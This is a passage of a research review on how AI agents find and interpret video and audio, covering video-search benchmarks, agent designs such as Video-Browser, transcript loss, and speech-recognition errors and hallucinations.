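The new version expands the December 2025 test from 210 questions to 660. Eight volunteers with postgraduate degrees wrote the questions. For each one, a volunteer watched a video, wrote a simple question about something in it, and then replaced the obvious search terms with indirect descriptions. Another volunteer checked the question against the recorded evidence, and the team threw out any with more than one possible answer.

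The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions include something to search for, such as a date, a platform or a word from the title. Level 2 questions describe the video only indirectly. Level 3 questions require several videos, and the agent may need a fact from one to find the next.

Agents answer 210 of the questions on the live web, where search results change over time. For the other 450, Liang and colleagues built a fixed collection of 12,455 videos, about 2,178 hours, so that every agent gets the same results for the same query. Half the videos last 1.6 minutes or less. The researchers also added decoys, which match a question's topic but don't contain the answer.

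### Finding and watching, measured separately

Liang and colleagues tested each step separately to distinguish failures to find the right video from failures to interpret it. They measured search by recall at *k* (R@*k*), the share of questions for which the right video is among the first *k* results. They compared three search methods, all of which could use only the videos' metadata.

BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks videos by how well the words in their metadata match the words in the query, and gives rare words more weight. BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are embedding models. They turn the query and each video's metadata into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, so a video can rank highly without sharing any words with the query. The researchers tried each method with the user's question unchanged, and with queries that three language models wrote from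 it. These are the R@10 figures:

| Query | BM25 (keywords) | BGE-M3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 7.2% | 23.2% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.5% | 19.2% | 37.5% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 23.9% | 29.5% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.9% | 32.5% | 49.6% |

Even at 100 results, keyword search with the unchanged question has a recall of only 15.0%, while the stronger embedding model reaches 75.6%. So the metadata usually contains some link to the question, even if they share few words. But an agent would have to sort through up to 100 videos to find the right one.

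Rewriting the user's question helps keyword search most. Rewrites from Gemini 3.1 Pro quadruple keyword search's recall but add only about one point to the recall of the stronger embedding model. Rewrites from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, double keyword recall but make both embedding models worse, probably because they leave out details that an embedding model could have used. An agent with a good search engine and a weak language model may do better to search with the user's original question.

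To test how well the models understand video, the researchers gave each one the right video. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 61.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 76.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.7%. Gemini's score was highest at Level 1 (87.3%) and lowest at Level 3 (73.8%).

### What a title leaves out

Uploaders write titles for people who might want to watch the video, so they are unlikely to mention details such as the can on the lawyer's table or a passing remark in a long video. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) includes a question in German that depends on a remark by a YouTuber who, while touring a driving game, says the designers gave a pavement the wrong surface.

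The way Liang and colleagues chose their decoys gives a rough measure of what metadata leaves out. A language model used the text about each candidate video, including any transcript, to classify whether the video contained the answer. The researchers then gave the model 16 frames from each of 707 videos it had ruled out, and it reclassified 40 of them, or about one in eighteen, as containing the answer.

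The mismatch in this test is partly deliberate, because the volunteers chose indirect descriptions so that a simple search wouldn't find the video. Someone who remembered the film's name would just type it, so the 7.2% figure doesn't estimate how often keyword search works for ordinary users.

### How Video-Browser searches

The Planner, one of Video-Browser's four components, writes the search queries with help from a store of earlier searches called Translation Memory. To build the store, Liang and colleagues automatically generated 1,000 training questions. For each one, they gave a language model the question and the metadata of the video that answers it, and the model proposed five queries. Software ran all five and kept the one that ranked the video highest, as long as the video was in the top three results. If no query put the video in the top three, the model tried once more. Of the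 store's 846 entries, 739 contain a query that worked and the rest contain only suggested search terms.

For a new question, the Planner receives the three memory entries with the most similar questions. In one published entry, the question is about the food that the main character eats in the opening scene of *Inception*, but the query that found the video was "chasing dreams facing challenges inception movie", which doesn't mention food. The Planner can learn from such examples what kind of wording uploaders use. With the memory, Gemini's R@10 in keyword search rose from 29.9% to 38.2%, but Qwen's rose only from 15.5% to 17.9%.

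The Watcher then picks one video from the ten results. For each one, it gets the metadata and 18 small frames with timestamps, which take about 2,000 tokens with Qwen. When the right video was among the ten, a model that read only the metadata picked it 57.4% of the time, and the Watcher picked it 75.3% of the time. But the right video was among the ten for only about a fifth of the questions, so the Watcher picked it for 15.6% of all questions.

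The Checker either ends the search or describes the missing evidence, and the search can run for up to three rounds. Finally, the Analyst studies the chosen videos, three on average, using 128 frames from each and a transcript. With Gemini, a question takes about 500,000 tokens, and this last step uses 85% of them.

Liang and colleagues compared Video-Browser with ordinary agents, which had the same search engine and a tool for watching videos but decided for themselves what to do next. In this table, a video counts as found if it appeared in any of the agent's search results, even if the agent didn't watch it. For questions with several source videos, finding one is enough.

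| Agent | Model | Right video found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.1% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.6% | 39.8% |
| Video-Browser | Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Video-Browser | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 45.1% |

Video-Browser more than doubled Qwen's accuracy, but only about a third of that gain came from the memory and the Watcher. Without them, the same sequence of components scored 22.2%. Adding the memory raised this to 25.1%, and adding the Watcher raised it to 27.3%. A weak model evidently benefits a lot from following a fixed routine.

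Gemini gained less, improving by 5.3 points, or 24 more correct answers out of 450. Sports questions account for 19 of those. It answered six fewer music questions correctly, and its accuracy fell slightly at Level 2, from 35.9% to 35.3%, where Translation Memory is supposed to help with indirect descriptions. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy also grew, from 21 to 39 points.

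### Is search really the main problem?

Liang and colleagues call search the more immediate bottleneck, and the figures for Qwen support this. Video-Browser's accuracy with Qwen would be about 62% if it found every right video and Qwen watched no better than before, compared with about 46% if Qwen made no mistakes with the videos it already finds but answered no other questions.

However, once a model can write decent queries, much of the difference in accuracy between models seems to arise after the search. Video-Browser found the right video equally often with Qwen and with Gemini, but its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with Gemini. The ordinary agents with GPT-5.4 and Gemini differed by less than two points in finding videos and by 12 points in answering questions correctly.

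Gemini's score is also surprisingly close to its recall. When the researchers gave it the right videos, it answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. At that rate, it would have scored about 38% using the videos it found itself, but it scored 45.1%. Videos that are easy to find may also be easier to understand. Some answers may also have come from other videos with the same information, or from the model's memory, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about a fifth of the live-web questions without any tools in the December 2025 tests. Search failures are therefore harder to separate from reasoning failures than the two tests suggest.

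The choice of keyword search also matters. Liang and colleagues used BM25, a keyword method, because an outside agent can't index a video platform itself and has to rely on the platform's own search. That is reasonable, but the platform's search may well be better than BM25. A single query from Gemini with Translation Memory had an R@10 of 57.8% with the stronger embedding model, compared with 38.2% with BM25. The researchers reported complete runs on the fixed collection only with BM25, so it is unclear how much of the problem would remain with better search.

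Changing the search tool can raise or lower a model's accuracy. When Aji and colleagues replaced the models' built-in search with Exa, an independent search service, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 26.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.7% to 22.2%.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *MERRIN* that reasoning was a more pressing problem than finding evidence. Their questions require agents to combine noisy and often conflicting sources, and giving the best agent the evidence raised its accuracy only from 40.1% to 47.7%. That agent also rarely looked for recordings, which a better video search engine wouldn't fix. Video and audio made up 5.5% of the evidence it retrieved, compared with 28.8% of the sources behind the questions.

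### Searching the pictures themselves

If metadata is the obstacle, searching the images themselves should remove it. The Video Browser Showdown, a contest in which experts search large video collections under time pressure, provides a test of this. In *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to the contest's 2026 winning software, which can compare a written query with still images from every video in the collection.

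In each of three runs, the agent found 9 of the 11 scenes that the organisers had described in words, and was often faster than the experts. In nearly half of its successful runs across all settings, the right scene ranked below 100th after the first query, so the agent recovered by rewording the query or changing its method. But the contest software accepted or rejected each answer, which is help that a research agent wouldn't get, and the agent submitted 59 wrong answers, compared with 10 from the experts.

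The agent did much worse where the videos looked alike. In another set of tasks, it had to use a written description to find a clip in the collection. It struggled with underwater footage and solved none of the tasks with surgical footage. In 146 of the 154 failed runs on these two collections, the right scene never appeared in the results. A description such as "a diver above a reef" would fit hundreds of scenes, no matter how good the index was. The comparison with human contestants isn't quite fair, because they had seen the clip itself.

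Picture search can also miss information in on-screen text or speech. *EVISTA* (2026) describes a search for a teacher lecturing on harmonic oscillation. Adding "harmonic oscillation" to the picture query didn't help because the phrase was written on the slide, but searching the on-screen text for it did. In another case, picture search didn't return the right moment in its first thousand images. Searching the on-screen text found the video but not the moment, and searching the speech found both. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each method is needed.

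Raw, unedited footage may be the hardest kind of video to find. *MMMORRF* (2025) describes MultiVENT 2.0 as a collection of 218,000 videos of world events with 3,906 queries. The collection separates raw footage from other kinds of video. *MAGMaR Shared Task System Description* (2025) reports results for an embedding model that can use text, sound and pictures. With all three, the model scored 0.78 and 0.69 out of 1 on two groups of queries, but only 0.39 on raw footage. On raw footage, it also scored 0.39 with text alone and 0.16 with only sound and pictures, so the text helped this model more than the sound and pictures did. The text combined the uploader's title and description with captions, including an automatic transcript of the speech.

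### Training an agent to search

Another approach is to train the model that does the searching. *VideoResearchAgent* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and gives it tools to search the web and YouTube, watch a video and locate objects in frames. The agent can skim a whole video by viewing a few frames, then look closely at a chosen section.

The researchers first needed practice questions that an agent couldn't answer from text. Their software starts with a video, picks out something visible in it, searches for another video on that subject, and repeats this to build a chain. In one example, the agent has to go from the James Webb Space Telescope to the Hubble telescope, find a video marking Hubble's thirtieth anniversary, and count the sections of the telescope's solar panels in a particular shot. They discarded any question that a model could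 answer from memory or with a text search, which left 3,534.

Next, a larger model, Seed-2.0-Pro, attempted these questions on the live web. Another model filtered out the poor attempts, and Qwen3.5-4B learned to imitate the remaining 2,301. Finally, reinforcement learning trained Qwen3.5-4B on a separate set of questions, rewarding correct answers.

Practising on the live web would have been too slow and unreliable for the agent. In a trial of 30 video searches, about a quarter failed, and the successful ones took 13 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a local imitation of YouTube search with 43,751 videos. If the right video came first too often, the agent could learn to trust the top result without checking it. To prevent this, the software sometimes moved the right video down the list or removed it, added misleading results, altered titles, or returned nothing.

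On the 210 live-web questions, accuracy rose from 30.0% before training to 36.7% after imitation and 40.5% after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a larger model without special training, scored a similar 39.5% with the same tools. Seed-2.0-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, also without special training, both reached 51.9%, so using a stronger model is still the surer way to improve accuracy.

Much of the improvement came from wasting fewer turns. Before training, the model reached its 50-turn limit on 60% of the questions, and half of its tool calls exactly repeated earlier ones. When a search returned nothing, it repeated the same query 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues had described similar repetition in text-based agents. After training, the model reached the limit on 2.9% of the questions and almost never repeated a failed query. It also used 75% fewer tokens, and the share of its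 tool calls that searched for or watched videos rose from 8% to 30%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that controlling the search is the main bottleneck, but their results don't entirely support this. GPT-5-mini never got stuck in a loop and rarely reached the limit, but answered only 31.4% of the questions correctly. Qwen3.5-Plus reached the limit on 26% of questions and still scored 43.3%. Repetition wastes effort, but an agent that avoids it can still search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds.

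The evidence for scrambling the search results is also weak. The researchers used 63 of the questions to compare training with and without scrambling. Over 70 training steps, the fitted trends imply a gain of about 2.7 percentage points with scrambling and 0.4 without it, a difference of less than two questions.

### Podcasts and other audio

Much less is known about how well agents find audio. *Navigating Speech Recording Collections with AI-Generated Illustrations* (2025) attributes the difficulty of searching podcasts and talks to the sequential nature of speech, which listeners can't skim like a page. The usual solution is to transcribe the speech and search the text, but newer embedding models can match a query directly to the sound.

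The choice of embedding model makes a large difference. In *MAEB* (2026), a comparison of audio embedding models, the best model scored about 83% at matching text to recordings in GigaSpeech, a collection of English speech. Several models designed for sound in general scored below 1%. *SSEmb* (2026) reports that searching speech directly works about as well as searching a transcript, and better in Thai, probably because speech recognition makes more mistakes with Thai. Direct search may therefore be most useful for languages with poor automatic transcripts.

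It could also find things that a transcript doesn't record. *Improving Large Audio-Language Model Embedding Baselines for Instruction-Aware Speech Retrieval* (2026) describes INSPIRE, a test that includes searches for a particular speaker, speaking style or background sound. Such a search might find a mayor making a promise in a weary voice, although the test uses short dialogues and synthetic speech, not long public meetings.

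*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, argues that a podcast search should return the episode along with the start and end of the relevant passage, so that a fact-checker can establish who said what and whether somebody corrected it later in the programme. It suggests using chapter markers and show notes to help rank the results, and notes that the available podcast datasets are small compared with those for text.

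These are tests of search systems or proposals for them, and none shows a research agent looking for a podcast on the open web. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026) tests agents with audio, but it gives them a recording to start their search from. The agent that Zhou and colleagues trained can search only web pages and YouTube, so it would have to find a podcast that isn't on YouTube through a page that mentions it.

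## What is lost when an agent reads only text about a recording?

An agent can find the right recording and still work only from text about it. How much this matters depends on the question. Text is a poor substitute when the answer is something shown on the screen, but a good transcript may contain everything a researcher needs from an interview. Automatic transcripts also contain mistakes, including phrases that nobody spoke, and an agent that can't play the recording is unlikely to notice them.

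### What the words leave out

A transcript of the council meeting would keep the mayor's sentence, "We'll do this one by spring", but very little else that the recording captured as the mayor spoke.

| Lost or weakened | In the council meeting | What a transcript usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The finger moving along the street | Nothing |
| On-screen detail | The street names on the map | Nothing, unless somebody reads them out |
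| Timing | A long pause before the promise | At best, the time at which each line starts |
| Tone | The sigh | Nothing |
| Who is speaking | The mayor, not a councillor | Sometimes a name, which may be wrong |
| Music and other sounds | The laugh | Sometimes a note such as "laughter" |

An agent can spot some of these gaps from the text. If it reads "this one", it could realise that it doesn't know which street the mayor meant and look for the picture. But the transcript may omit the sigh and the laugh, and without them the sentence reads as a firm promise. Transcripts often leave out hesitation too. *Beyond WER* (2026) puts "um" and similar fillers at 5–10% of spontaneous speech, and cites a finding that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words.

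Text about a recording, such as a news report of the meeting, has different gaps from a transcript. The reporter might name the street, which the transcript doesn't, but leave out the deadline. The writer of a plot summary or match report chooses what to mention, and a later question may be about something the writer left out.

### How far plot summaries went in December 2025

The first version of Liang and colleagues' test shows how much an agent could do with only text about a recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 19.5% of the 210 questions correctly without any tools and 23.8% with web search, a gain of only nine questions. OpenAI's research agent, o4-mini-deep-research, scored 22.9%.

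With search, Gemini did best on subjects that people write about in detail. It answered 11 of 19 questions on television series and 19 of 61 on films, but only 4 of 45 on sport and 2 of 22 on games. The researchers say this is because television episodes have plot summaries, while much less is written about what happens from moment to moment in a match or a video game.

Difficulty accounts for part of the difference. Sixteen of the 19 television questions were at Level 1, the easiest, while 31 of the 45 sports questions were at Level 2. The games questions are a fairer comparison with television, since 13 of the 22 were at Level 1, and Gemini still answered only two correctly.

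### Taking away the transcripts, then the images

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues measured the loss more directly by removing inputs from their Video-Browser agent. They ran it with Qwen3-VL-8B on the 450 fixed-collection questions. The agent kept the titles and other metadata in every run.

| What the agent received | Correct answers | Right video found | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
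|---|---|---|---|
| Images and transcripts | 27.3% | 46.2% | 57 points |
| Images only | 19.8% | 45.3% | 65 points |
| Transcripts only | 9.8% | 46.0% | 71 points |

The agent found the right video about equally often in every condition, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy came after the search. Without images, it got 44 questions right instead of 123. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy (last column) also grew, which is worrying because an agent that knew what it was missing would have become less confident as its accuracy fell.

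Transcripts still helped the agent answer 34 more questions correctly, and complete, accurate ones might have helped with a few more. The researchers cut each transcript off at 25,000 characters, roughly half an hour of talk, and about a tenth of the videos in the collection are longer than that. The transcripts also contained mistakes made by the version of Whisper that produced them.

These scores can't be compared with those from December because the questions and the search system were both different. Video-Browser with Qwen scored 19% on the 210 live-web questions and 27.3% on the 450 new ones, but the higher score isn't evidence that the agent improved.

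Neither version shows how often real research needs the images. Liang and colleagues wanted to test video browsing rather than ordinary web search, so they kept only questions that require visual evidence. An agent with only a transcript was bound to do badly on them. A transcript may be enough for someone who wants to know what a minister told a committee.

### What listening adds

A transcript leaves out sound as well as pictures. In *AUDITA* (2026), a set of questions about audio, GPT-4o answered 7.3% of the questions correctly from a Whisper transcript and 14.9% when given the audio itself. The paper attributes such differences to melody, timbre and instruments, which a transcript can't capture.

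Even so, 14.9% is a low score, and current models are much less reliable with other sounds than with speech. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips. Many of the questions contain a false premise, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a clip of a doorbell. On questions about a clip's contents, Gemini 3.7 Flash made unsupported claims in 9.5% of its answers about speech, 62.6% about everyday sounds and 73.6% about music. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce. But people also put false premises in their questions to research agents, usually without knowing it.

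Other tests show a similar weakness. When 13 models described recordings for *AudioCapBench* (2026), most did best with speech, and the highest score for music was 5.7 out of 10. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) asked models and four people to identify activities from their sounds, with four options for each. On one part of the test, the models averaged 27.5%, barely better than guessing, while the people averaged 58%. *SCENEBench* (2026) suggests that audio models focus on transcribing speech and less on cues such as whether the source of a sound is moving.

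High scores on audio tests can also be misleading. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the questions from three such tests without any audio. The models kept 60–72% of their usual scores, evidently because they could answer many of the questions from the wording and general knowledge. An agent that replaces transcripts with a native model will therefore recover some of the lost sound, but probably much less than a person would hear.

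### How often transcripts are wrong

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. At 5%, the transcript of an hour-long talk of 9,000 words contains about 450 errors. The rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words.

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven recognisers, including Whisper, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. They took recordings of real people and added problems such as echo. These are the average word error rates in English:

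| Condition | Read aloud | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Distortion from excessive volume | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% |

Human listeners had an error rate of only 4.7% on a sample of the test's recordings, so most of the speech was intelligible. Conditions at a public meeting are closer to those in the right-hand column than the left, and may well include both an echo and a distant microphone.

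Errors also depend on the speaker and the language. For children speaking English, the seven recognisers had error rates between 18% and 29%. With regional Mandarin accents, six of them got 38–63% of the characters wrong, while Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 7.5% wrong. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reports word error rates for Whisper of 7.3% in English, 9.1% in Russian and 64.3% in Kazakh. That test used synthetic voices, which Tay and colleagues found much easier for Whisper than real ones, at least with children's speech.

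Studies disagree somewhat about how well speech recognisers handle accented English. Tay and colleagues found error rates of only 2–7% for non-native speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 and found large gaps between standard accents and the accent that the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English in one dataset to 26 for Vietnamese English in another. The results differ partly because Metzger and colleagues deliberately chose the worst accent in each dataset and included older systems. But newer systems weren't reliably better. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

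An overall error rate also gives every word equal weight. A recogniser that misspells one surname throughout an interview can still have a low error rate, but an agent searching the transcript for that name will find nothing. *Beyond WER* notes that few studies of accented speech report how well recognisers transcribe names.

### Words that nobody said

A misheard word usually sounds something like the right one. Speech recognisers also invent text that has no basis in the audio, and these errors are harder to spot because the invented text is often fluent. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem in recognisers built on language models to too much attention to text, which leads the model to continue a plausible sentence instead of transcribing the audio.

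Silence and background noise are a common cause of invented text in transcripts. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that Whisper repeatedly produces certain phrases when it receives sounds without speech. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on three collections of such sounds, and it wrote text for 44%, 76% and 21% of the clips. Their adjustment to the model cut these figures to 8%, 3% and 1%, but it also rejected between 0.4% and 10% of clips containing speech across the versions of Whisper they tested.

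Invented text is much rarer in ordinary recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that found invented text in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. About 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented text in transcriptions of real speech. The researchers ran seven speech recognisers on company earnings calls, selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed, and had people mark any text that matched nothing in the audio. Between 21% and 44% of the transcriptions contained invented text, depending on the recogniser. The researchers deliberately chose difficult clips, so these rates don't represent ordinary recordings.

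Most of the recognisers' inventions were short stock phrases, and the most common included "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes". In the transcript of a hearing, an invented "yes" after a question would read as an answer. A language model judged that more than a quarter of the inventions severely distorted the meaning, even for the recognisers with the mildest errors. Some inventions appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost perfect.

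### From a bad transcript to a false quotation

Suppose a councillor asks the mayor whether parking charges will go up. The mayor says nothing and shuffles some papers, and the speech recogniser writes "Yes." Whisper calculates a probability that a stretch of sound contains no speech, but an ordinary transcript doesn't include it, so the invented word looks like the real ones around it.

The agent searches the transcript for parking charges and finds a clear question followed by a clear answer. It infers from the context that the mayor is answering. The report then states that the mayor said "yes" to higher charges, and links to the right minute of the video. It has presented the recogniser's guess as a sourced quotation from the mayor. A second model that checks the quotation against the transcript will find an exact match, so only someone who plays the recording will discover the mistake.

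A single wrong letter or word can also reverse a speaker's meaning. Tay and colleagues describe a recogniser that turned "no I can" into "no I can't". Such errors may be more likely than others to reach a report, because an agent looks for statements that bear directly on its question, and a reversed answer is more striking than a misspelt adjective. However, the studies of speech recognition examine only transcripts, so they don't show how often these errors appear in finished reports.

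Automatic checks help only partly. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper's output caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Comparing two recognisers can also miss inventions, because all seven in the study often invented the same phrases, so two of them could write "yeah" over the same noise. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful passages and flagging them for another transcription or a human check. An agent could then at least avoid quoting them.

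### When a transcript is enough

In many interviews, hearings and lectures, the evidence is what people say. If the speaker is close to the microphone and the speech recogniser handles the language and accent well, it may make few enough errors for an agent to follow the argument easily. A published transcript that somebody has corrected should be more accurate, but it can still contain errors. Barański and colleagues' annotators often found them in the reference transcripts supplied with the earnings calls. Lectures need more care than interviews because a speaker may say "as you can see here" and leave part of the argument on a slide.

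At Gemini's default settings, reading a transcript also costs less than a twentieth as much as watching the recording. Transcribing speech can defend against some attacks hidden in the sound.

The other advantage of a transcript is that people can check it. Tay and colleagues argue that transcripts remain useful even when models can work directly from sound, because people can inspect them and software can index them. A reader can look up a quoted sentence and see what came before and after. If a model that processes a recording directly misunderstands it and reports only its conclusion, the reader has no transcript in which to look for the mistake.

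An agent can use both the text and the recording. It can choose which passage to play from the transcript, as Google's newer way of handling video does, and then play that passage before quoting it. Foo and colleagues' results suggest that short extracts are often enough, since only 3–4% of the test questions that required audio needed the complete clip.

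## How is research with video and audio tested?

An agent can answer a question about a recording from memory, from an article or by luck, so a high score on a test doesn't always show that the agent can use video and audio. The meaning of a score depends largely on five design choices: whether to supply the recording, how to exclude questions that don't need it, whether to use the live web, whether to grade the evidence as well as the answer, and who does the grading.

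### Supplying the video

In video browsing, the agent has to find the video that holds the answer, as Video-Browser did. In video-conditioned research, the user supplies a video and the agent searches the web for information that isn't in the video. *Watching, Reasoning and Searching* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced VideoDR, a test of video-conditioned research. One question is about a museum it doesn't name, so the agent has to identify the museum from the video. The agent then has to find the exhibits that visitors are told not to miss, pick the one closest to the entrance and give its catalogue number, which isn't in the video.

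Later tests keep this basic design. The questions in *VideoSearcher* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) may need an image search as well as a text search. In *Video-DeepResearch* (Fang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents extended simple questions written by people, so that a question about a basketball player might become one about his team or awards. *Thinking Beyond Videos* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by video length and research difficulty. *OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes sound, and *GroundedVDR* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence as well as the answer.

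| Test | First released | Questions | Best result by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDR | January 2026 | 100, later 500 | 53.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 500 questions) |
| OmniGAIA | February 2026 | 360 | 62.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| VideoSearch-QA, from *VideoSearcher* | July 2026 | 278 | 65.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| VideoDR-Bench, from *Video-DeepResearch* | August 2026 | 200 | 60.0% (the researchers' own agent) |
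| VideoRover-Bench, from *Thinking Beyond Videos* | August 2026 | 300 | 58.0% (the researchers' own agent) |
| GroundedVDR | October 2026 | 100 | 76.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These scores don't show which tests are harder, because each paper tested different systems. None of the papers tested the newest models of late 2026.

Supplying the video removes the step at which Video-Browser most often failed, so an agent could get full marks on any of these tests without being able to find a video itself. GroundedVDR is a little closer to ordinary research, since agents receive the video's address and have to install any extra tools they want for playing it. But its scores don't show whether an agent failed to open the video or opened it and misunderstood it.

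Finding one video is also easier than finding all the relevant ones. The Video Browser Showdown, which Jäckl and colleagues used to test their agent, includes ad-hoc search, where contestants look for as many matching scenes as possible. An agent needs this ability to write a report that compares several recordings of the same event, but none of the six tests measures it.

Similar tests, including MM-BrowseComp and BrowseComp-V3, exist for research with text and still images. They avoid some of the difficulty of video and audio, because a still image has no sound and the agent doesn't have to find the right moment in it.

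### Losing hold of the video

When a test supplies the video, its designers also have to decide whether the agent can go back to it, and in VideoDR it can't. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared a fixed workflow with a free-running agent under this rule. In the fixed workflow, a model first writes notes on the relevant clues in the video, and the search then uses only the question and the notes. The free-running agent receives the video and the question together and decides when to search and what to search for.

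| Model | Workflow, all questions | Free agent, all questions | Workflow, hardest questions | Free agent, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.8% | 53.6% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 47.4% | 32.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35.0% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.6% | 33.6% | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.8% | 21.8% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.0% | 15.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

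The researchers conclude that free-running agents don't consistently beat fixed workflows. They attribute this to goal drift, in which the agent loses track of what it saw in the video over several rounds of searching, and irrelevant search results make the drift worse. The workflow's notes protect against this because the model can reread them.

The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The free agent did better overall with four of the six models. On the 217 hardest questions, where drift should matter most, four models did worse as free agents, but each answered only three to five fewer questions correctly. The researchers' eight categories of error don't include drift, so they didn't count how often it happened. *AdaVDR* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on VideoDR, with the free agent ahead for every model tested both ways, although Qwen3.5-9B gained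 only two percentage points.

Letting the agent rewatch the video seems to help. VideoRover, the agent that Liu, Ma and colleagues trained, can return to any part of the video and view it in more detail. Without that tool, its average score fell from 57.7% to 49.6%. A real research agent could usually reopen a video, so VideoDR's rule probably makes drift look like a bigger problem than it would be in practice.

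### Questions that models can answer without research

To check that VideoDR's questions needed both the video and the web, an annotator tried to answer each one with web search alone and with the video alone. The researchers discarded any question the annotator could answer either way.

This doesn't exclude questions that a model can answer from memory. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 57% of VideoDR's questions correctly while using a text tool about once every eight questions and never using a visual tool. Liu, Ma and colleagues also measured 57% when they gave GPT-5 no tools. Evidently it could recall many of the facts that it was supposed to look up.

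Fang and colleagues go further and suggest that GPT-5 relied only on its memory. However, their agents receive the video, or still images from it, along with the question. GPT-5 could have recognised a museum from those images without calling a tool to look more closely. Its score shows that many questions didn't require a web search, but they may still have required the video.

A filter that uses a model has a similar weakness, because a large model can answer from memory some questions that a small model has to research. When preparing questions for VideoRover-Bench, Liu, Ma and colleagues discarded those that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, could answer without searching. Gemini 3 Flash still answered 175 of the 300 final questions correctly with no tools, while VideoRover answered 174 with them. VideoRover is also a small model, and without web tools its average score across VideoDR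 and VideoRover-Bench fell from 57.7% to 13.9%.

Gao and colleagues included recent events in VideoSearch-QA so that models could rely less on memory. With tools, GPT-5.2's score rose from 39% to 57%, but Gemini 3 Flash answered only eight more of the 278 questions correctly. Publishing scores with and without tools, as they did, shows readers how much the research added.

Liang, Wang and colleagues checked GroundedVDR's questions more thoroughly:

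1. Models from several families tried each question with neither the video nor the web, and then with the video alone.
2. A web-search agent tried it without the video.
3. Each model made several attempts, and one correct answer was enough to send the question to human reviewers.
4. The reviewers removed the question if the model had remembered the answer, or had simply read it off the screen or heard somebody say it. They kept it if the model had made a lucky guess or the automatic grader had made a mistake.

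Reviewers also checked the questions that no model had answered. In total, they removed 24% of the candidates. A later model that knows more may still be able to answer questions that the models used in these checks could not.

The researchers also wanted the video to narrow down the web search. In a weaker question, the agent only has to recognise one object in one frame, and the rest is ordinary web research. Where possible, the annotators therefore recorded wrong answers that fit only some of the clues. For a question about the street that the mayor pointed to, for example, a good wrong answer would be another street on the council's repair list.

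### Testing what agents hear

Most of these tests mainly cover visual content. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their work may not cover audio understanding. GroundedVDR allows a piece of evidence to be visual, audio or both, but doesn't report separate scores for each type.

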